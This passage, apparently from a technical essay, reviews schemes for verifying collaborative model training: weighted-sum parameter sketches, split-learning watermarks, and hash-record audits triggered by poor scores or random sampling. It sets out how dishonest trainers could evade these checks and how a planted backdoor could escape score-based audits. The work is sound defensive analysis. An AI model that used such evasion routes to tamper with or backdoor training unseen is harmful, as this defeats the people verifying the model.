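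The sketch saves time because the program does not have to copy or hash every parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, 3 and 5, and its sketch is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. Changing either parameter alone changes the sketch, so a cheat must change both in exactly the right proportion to keep it at 5.8. A large model's sketch contains many such sums, so a cheat must change many parameters at once. The program also compares a randomly chosen parameter each time it repeats an update, and this check is more likely to find the cheat when many parameters have changed.

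The same kind of weighted sum was a weak point in VeriML, so an attacker who knows the sketch might be able to get around it. Liu and Sharma tested this on a model with 100 million parameters, changing it only in ways that should have left the sketch the same, but tiny numerical differences revealed every attempt. For a 2-billion-parameter model on two graphics cards, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

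If the system checks 1% of updates, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one bad update when a run contains 300 of them, but only a 1% chance when the run contains one. Liu and Sharma argue that a cheat who kept restarting would need about 100 full runs to get one that passed every check. This is true only if each run contains about 460 bad updates. With a single bad update, 99 runs in 100 would pass. Protection against repeated attempts has to come from another of their rules, which allows one attempt per registered run and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

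The whole record also depends on the program that writes it, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program's code to make it hard to understand, and they assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract its code or change it without invalidating the record. This is a strong assumption about someone who controls the machine and can study the program for as long as they like. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would be safer, but Liu and Sharma chose scrambled code for speed.

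### A performance threshold followed by a watermark test

*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a final performance check with a second test designed for split training. One client supplies the data, several trainers each hold one stage of the model, and a trusted verifier decides whom to pay.

1. The verifier collects all the stages, assembles the model and measures its accuracy. If this is below an agreed threshold, the verifier rejects the run and pays nobody.
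2. If the model passes, the verifier looks in each stage for a watermark, a pattern of bits hidden in the parameters.

A trainer's watermark comes from a hash of the activations from the previous stage, combined with the trainer's identity and a secret number from the organiser. The trainer adds it in a short extra round after the main training. Nobody can prepare a watermark in advance, because it depends on the previous stage's output. In experiments with small image and text classifiers, the verifier recovered about 99% of the watermark bits, and the watermarks had little effect on accuracy.

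Passing both tests is not enough to show that a model was trained correctly, although Deng and colleagues treat it as enough. A valid watermark shows that the trainer took part in the final round, but it is little evidence of how the earlier training went. Bob could send false gradients throughout the run and then add a perfect watermark. The researchers rule this out by assuming that trainers may be lazy or curious but will not sabotage the model.

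The chain can also lead the verifier to blame the wrong trainer. Suppose Bob adds his watermark and sends his activations to Carol, but later gives the verifier a slightly different stage that still contains his watermark. The verifier recalculates Bob's activations from this stage and gets a different hash from the one Carol used, so Carol fails even though Bob passes. Ordinary rounding differences could have the same effect, since any change in the activations changes the hash completely. The experiments ran on a single server, so they did not test this.

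The order of the two tests can also hurt honest trainers. If the model falls short of the accuracy threshold, the verifier stops without running the second test, and the honest trainers lose their pay along with whoever caused the problem.

### Letting the final check trigger an audit

A group could instead audit a run only if the finished model scores poorly. During training, each party would sign hashes of its parameters and of the messages it sends and receives, and the parties would keep these records even if the model passed its test. If it failed, an auditor would repeat the run and search for the first point where the results differed from the records.

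A mismatched hash would identify the step and the stage, and therefore the responsible party. If every hash matched, the parties would know that everyone had followed the instructions and that they should look for the cause in the code, the data or bad luck. All the hashes would have matched for the SmolLM3 bug and the two outlying *PolyPythias* runs, so nobody would have lost a place in the group over them.

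If one run in ten fails its test, these audits add an average of 10% to the computing, plus the work of keeping records, while duplication adds 100%. An audit can also replace the rerun that the parties would need anyway, because an auditor who correctly repeats the training from start to finish produces the model the parties wanted, unless the instructions were at fault.

The auditor has to reproduce honest results exactly, using rounding logs or a library such as RepOps. The auditor also needs everyone's layers. A group that wants to keep its layers private would have to audit each stage in a trusted execution environment and store the messages as well as their hashes.

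Tampering that leaves performance intact, such as a backdoor, does not trigger audits that depend on a poor score, so some audits have to be random regardless of the score.

With 10% extra computing, a group that trains many models could check every step of one run in ten or a random tenth of the steps in every run. If a saboteur tampers with a single step, either plan has a 10% chance of finding it. If the saboteur tampers with 20 steps of one run, full audits still have a 10% chance of covering that run, while scattered checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one bad step. Scattered checks are therefore better against a backdoor that fades unless the saboteur keeps reinforcing it. They also suit a group that trains only one model.

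The parties should keep the records even after a model has passed. Someone may discover a backdoor's trigger months later, and an auditor could use them to find the step at which a participant first departed from the agreed training.
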